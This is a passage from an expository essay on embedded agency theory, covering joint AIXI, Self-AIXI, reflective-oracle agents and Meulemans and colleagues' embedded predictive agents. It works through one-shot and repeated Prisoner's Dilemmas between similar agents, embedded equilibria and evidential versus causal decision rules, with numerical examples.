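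Joint AIXI has a version of AIXI's defect. Its own choices are harder to compute than anything the universes it considers can produce, so none of those universes describes it correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. They show that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the rewards so far tends to zero. This follows from an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before. On some of these sequences, which no program can compute, the Solomonoff prior's predictions never converge on the copied bits. If it gives the right bit a probability of 0.9 each time, for example, the product of these probabilities falls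 to about 0.35 after ten such steps and keeps shrinking.

AIXI's own mixture doesn't fail here, because it gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight whatever the actions are. The probability it gives to the correct rewards therefore never falls below that weight. So joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's, meaning that its probabilities don't always stay at or above some fixed positive fraction of AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

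Solomonoff proposed correcting the prior at every step by scaling up the weights of the other programs to make up for those that stop producing output. With this correction, the mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, even when an adversary chooses the actions. The corrected mixture succeeds on the sequence that defeats the original in the copying example, so the lost probability must have gone to programs that stop, not to programs that predict the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, but this is an open problem.

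Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever take the adversary's actions. The negative results show that the usual guarantee does not hold, but the agent might still learn well from the actions it actually chooses.

### Planning one step ahead and trusting oneself

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a separate one over its own possible policies, called its self-model, which it updates on actions. It looks for the best next action, assuming that afterwards it will act as its self-model predicts. As it keeps choosing better actions than the self-model predicted, updating on those actions brings the improvements into later predictions. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI under certain conditions, including that its own policy is among the policies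 it considers. They didn't show how to meet this condition, but a reflective oracle provides a way.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the one-step plan with a joint mixture ξ of machines that call a reflective oracle. His agent takes an action

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Big]$$

where rᵢ is the reward in cycle i and γᵢ its discount. The expectation also covers the agent's own later actions. A machine with the same oracle can compute this rule, so the agent is one of its own hypotheses. If such a machine can compute the environment too, the agent learns to predict what happens to it, and joint AIXI's failure can't occur.

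With the oracle, it also matters little whether the agent uses one joint mixture or Self-AIXI's two, because each gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other does. According to Wyeth, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and his own agent can learn that it isn't.

Predicting its own actions helps an agent when something interferes with them. Suppose a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in one room flips bits in its memory. Working in that room is worth 10 if the robot behaves as planned and 0 if it malfunctions, which happens 80% of the time. Working elsewhere is worth 5. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it values the room at 10 and keeps going back in. Wyeth's agent learns how it behaves there, values the room at 2 and stays out.

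The same caution can also do harm. In Wyeth's "Sink or swim" example, an agent wants to get from one island to another and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Let reaching the other island be worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. An agent that plans its whole route jumps in and swims. Wyeth's agent jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim once it is in the water, and if it never jumps, it never finds out whether it would. Catt and colleagues have a condition that excludes such cases, but Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

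Wyeth proposed a self-trust assumption in its place. For some small δ, the agent gives at least 1 − δ of its belief to the hypothesis that it is in the true environment and follows this rule. He published a proof that the agent then acts almost optimally in a deterministic environment, but later added a note that the theorem is broken and that he doesn't think it holds as stated. The gap in the proof concerns actions the agent doesn't take.

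The island example shows how serious this gap is. Suppose the agent stays put and assigns 99% of its belief to the hypothesis that describes it correctly. This hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so the agent discards it when considering what would happen if it jumped, and relies entirely on the hypotheses that hold the other 1%. If those predict that it would sink, jumping looks worthless and the agent stays put, just as the trusted hypothesis predicted. The spurious proofs that cause problems for proof-based agents have the same structure. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem.

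### Beliefs that connect the agent with its surroundings

Wyeth expected that learning from one's own actions would matter in games against copies, but he hadn't studied such games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about them. In its model, a universe is a probability distribution over histories of alternating actions and percepts, seen from one agent's position. The action probabilities make up that agent's policy π, and the percept probabilities make up its environment ν, which may contain other agents.

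The agent weighs many universes and updates the weights after each of its own actions as well as after each percept. It then plans optimally with the resulting predictions, which Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded best response. Because a weight w(π, ν) belongs to a pair, the agent can believe that certain policies and environments go together. The strength of this connection in a universe is

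$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Meulemans and colleagues call S the degree of functional similarity. If S is zero for every universe, the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent that stands outside its environment. They expect positive values of S to be common because agents often share an origin, such as two AI systems built from the same base model, or arrive separately at the same solution to a problem.

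Connected beliefs also help with prediction. The agent's total expected prediction loss in a universe is at most −log w(π, ν). For an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment, the limit is higher by S. Because these are only upper limits, the actual losses may be equal, but on average over the agent's own prior, the connected beliefs never predict worse.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

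Suppose two agents play a single round with the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's example: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 for a lone defector. One agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy of it. Otherwise, it regards the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool as its own, in which half the weight belongs to policies that cooperate. With α = 0.6, the possible universes have these weights:

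| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

When the agent considers cooperating, only the first row remains, and the other agent cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. When it considers defecting, only the second row remains, and the other agent defects with probability 0.8. This is the 80% match from Soares and Fallenstein's example, where cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist would keep the weights fixed while comparing the actions. The other agent would cooperate with probability 0.5 either way, so defecting would be worth 2 and cooperating 1.

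Whether the agent cooperates doesn't depend on how many policies in the pool cooperate. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does, and the other's cooperation raises it by 2. Choosing to cooperate raises the probability that the other cooperates by α, so the agent expects to gain 2α − 1 and cooperates whenever α is above one half. The two choices are connected only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, since no universe on its list contains a causal link between them.

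Meulemans and colleagues also let the game repeat between two agents that are in fact copies but don't know it. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to cooperate for the sake of later rewards. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has given this history probability mₖ, while the hypothesis of independent draws has given it mₖ². The agents start to cooperate as soon as

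$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

With α = 0.3 and some invented values of mₖ, the game goes as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | Cooperate |

They cooperate from then on. If mₖ never fell below 0.45, they would defect forever, so the prior determines the outcome.

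Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. This overstates the case because it compares the copy with only one alternative at a time. If a policy takes 100 bits to specify, a universe with a copy has about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a universe with one particular other 100-bit policy. But there may be nearly 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, and together they can weigh about as much as the copy. Simplicity makes the copy a serious hypothesis from the start, but the agent must observe matching behaviour to rule out the alternatives.

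### A predictor that programs can consult about itself

These agents can learn about each other only if their list of universes includes universes that contain agents like them. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to meet this condition and also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal mixture ρ over machines that can consult an oracle about ρ. The oracle answers whether ρ gives a bit b a probability above p after a string x.

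The definition is circular because the oracle's answers determine the machines' outputs, those outputs determine ρ, and ρ determines which answers are correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some set of answers meets all these requirements at once. The inductor exists in this sense, but their proof doesn't give a program that computes it.

Reflective oracles give arbitrary answers about machines that never stop, and these answers enter any mixture built with the oracles. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a conceptual drawback. The inductor leaves the missing probability out, as Solomonoff's original prior does. This makes little difference to prediction in computable environments, where the mixture converges either way.

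However, the inductor imposes two restrictions. All agents that use it have the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. Each machine must also set a limit on the number of queries for the next bit before it makes any of them. An agent can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead and must rely on its self-model for later steps, which brings back the problem of the swimmer. Meulemans and colleagues report that the condition Catt and colleagues used against this problem fails for Solomonoff mixtures. They obtain convergence without that condition by letting the agents plan further ahead over time.

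### Equilibria between embedded agents

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Embedded agents don't assume that the others' strategies would stay the same if they changed their own, so Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens, though they can be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

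Mutual cooperation in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is such an equilibrium. Neither agent ever defects, so defection has probability 0 and an agent can't condition on it directly. Meulemans and colleagues therefore start from beliefs that give mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε and mutual defection probability ε, and let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, an agent that conditions on its own defection infers that the other defects too. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

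Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on which case the agent assigns probability ε. If it assigns ε to the case where it defects alone, it expects a payoff of 3 from defecting, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Both sets of beliefs give the same predictions in the limit, so no observation can favour one over the other.

The embedded equilibrium removes some of this freedom by requiring all agents to share one distribution over the universes that are possible given how their policies are related. The agents use this distribution to work out what an untaken action would imply.

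| Equilibrium | What an agent assumes about the others if it deviates | Can both cooperate in the one-round game? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | They keep their strategies | No |
| Correlated (players follow private signals from a common source) | They still follow their own signals | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply | Yes |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared distribution implies | Yes |

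In an endlessly repeated game where everyone sees all actions and knows their own payoffs, embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all have the same mixture, their behaviour also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

These results are much less informative about environments in which agents must learn their rewards, because any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium there, given suitable beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that deviating from its policy would be disastrous, as in the perverse priors that Leike and Hutter built for AIXI. An ordinary Bayesian agent can also reach mutual cooperation in such a setting if it believes that its environment copies its actions. It then cooperates because of a false causal belief, whereas the embedded agent cooperates because it thinks the other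 agent resembles it.

### What these agents can value

Meulemans and colleagues define the value of a universe λ after a history h as the agent's own expected reward, discounted by a factor γ:

$$V_\lambda(h)=(1-\gamma)\,E_\lambda\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k\;\Big|\;h\Big]$$

Joint AIXI and Wyeth's agent also maximise reward, and none of these agents values another program for its own sake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent wants its copy to cooperate only because that raises the agent's own payoff.

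The universe model doesn't require this restriction. Each hypothesis describes a complete universe, so a utility function on the universe program's run could replace the reward, as in Mennen's proposal for AIXI's environment programs. Such an agent could care about other programs that its universe runs for their own sake. But like Mennen's agent, it would evaluate one universe at a time and stop caring about any universe that its observations rule out.

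A utility function of this kind would also have an odd side effect. Suppose the agent wants its universe to run a certain program, and agents in universes that run that program tend to press a red button. Pressing the button would then raise the weight of those universes in the agent's calculation, so the agent would press it even if the button does not affect whether the program runs.

### Acting on good news

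The same objection applies to agents that value only reward, because an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it, as in Evidential Blackmail. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having come from a faulty production line. Faulty agents get a reward of 0.1 and sound ones get 0.9. Pressing a button adds 0.1 in either case. Faulty agents press it 90% of the time and sound ones 10%.

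| Rule | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Causal | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50 |

The evidential agent doesn't press the button, and it gives up 0.1 without gaining anything because not pressing doesn't repair a fault. It makes this choice by the same calculation that led it to cooperate with a likely copy.

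Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation that the causal rule excludes. They add that the evidential rule suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Their main defence is that holding the other agents' policies fixed is an assumption, and an inaccurate one when those policies have a common origin. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who describes cases where causal reasoners choose inconsistently over time.

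This is a good argument for connected beliefs but a weaker one for acting on every connection, since the beliefs about the production line are also connected, and correctly so. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that S measures any connection between policy and environment, including ones that have nothing to do with similar agents. Their formula therefore can't distinguish a copy's choice, which comes from the same reasoning as the agent's own, from a fault that merely makes certain choices more likely.

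Experience sometimes solves the problem. If the agent can choose again after its first reward, it already knows whether it is faulty. Pressing the button then gives it no new evidence about this, so it presses. But if the fault becomes apparent only at the end of the agent's life, the agent may leave the button alone until then.
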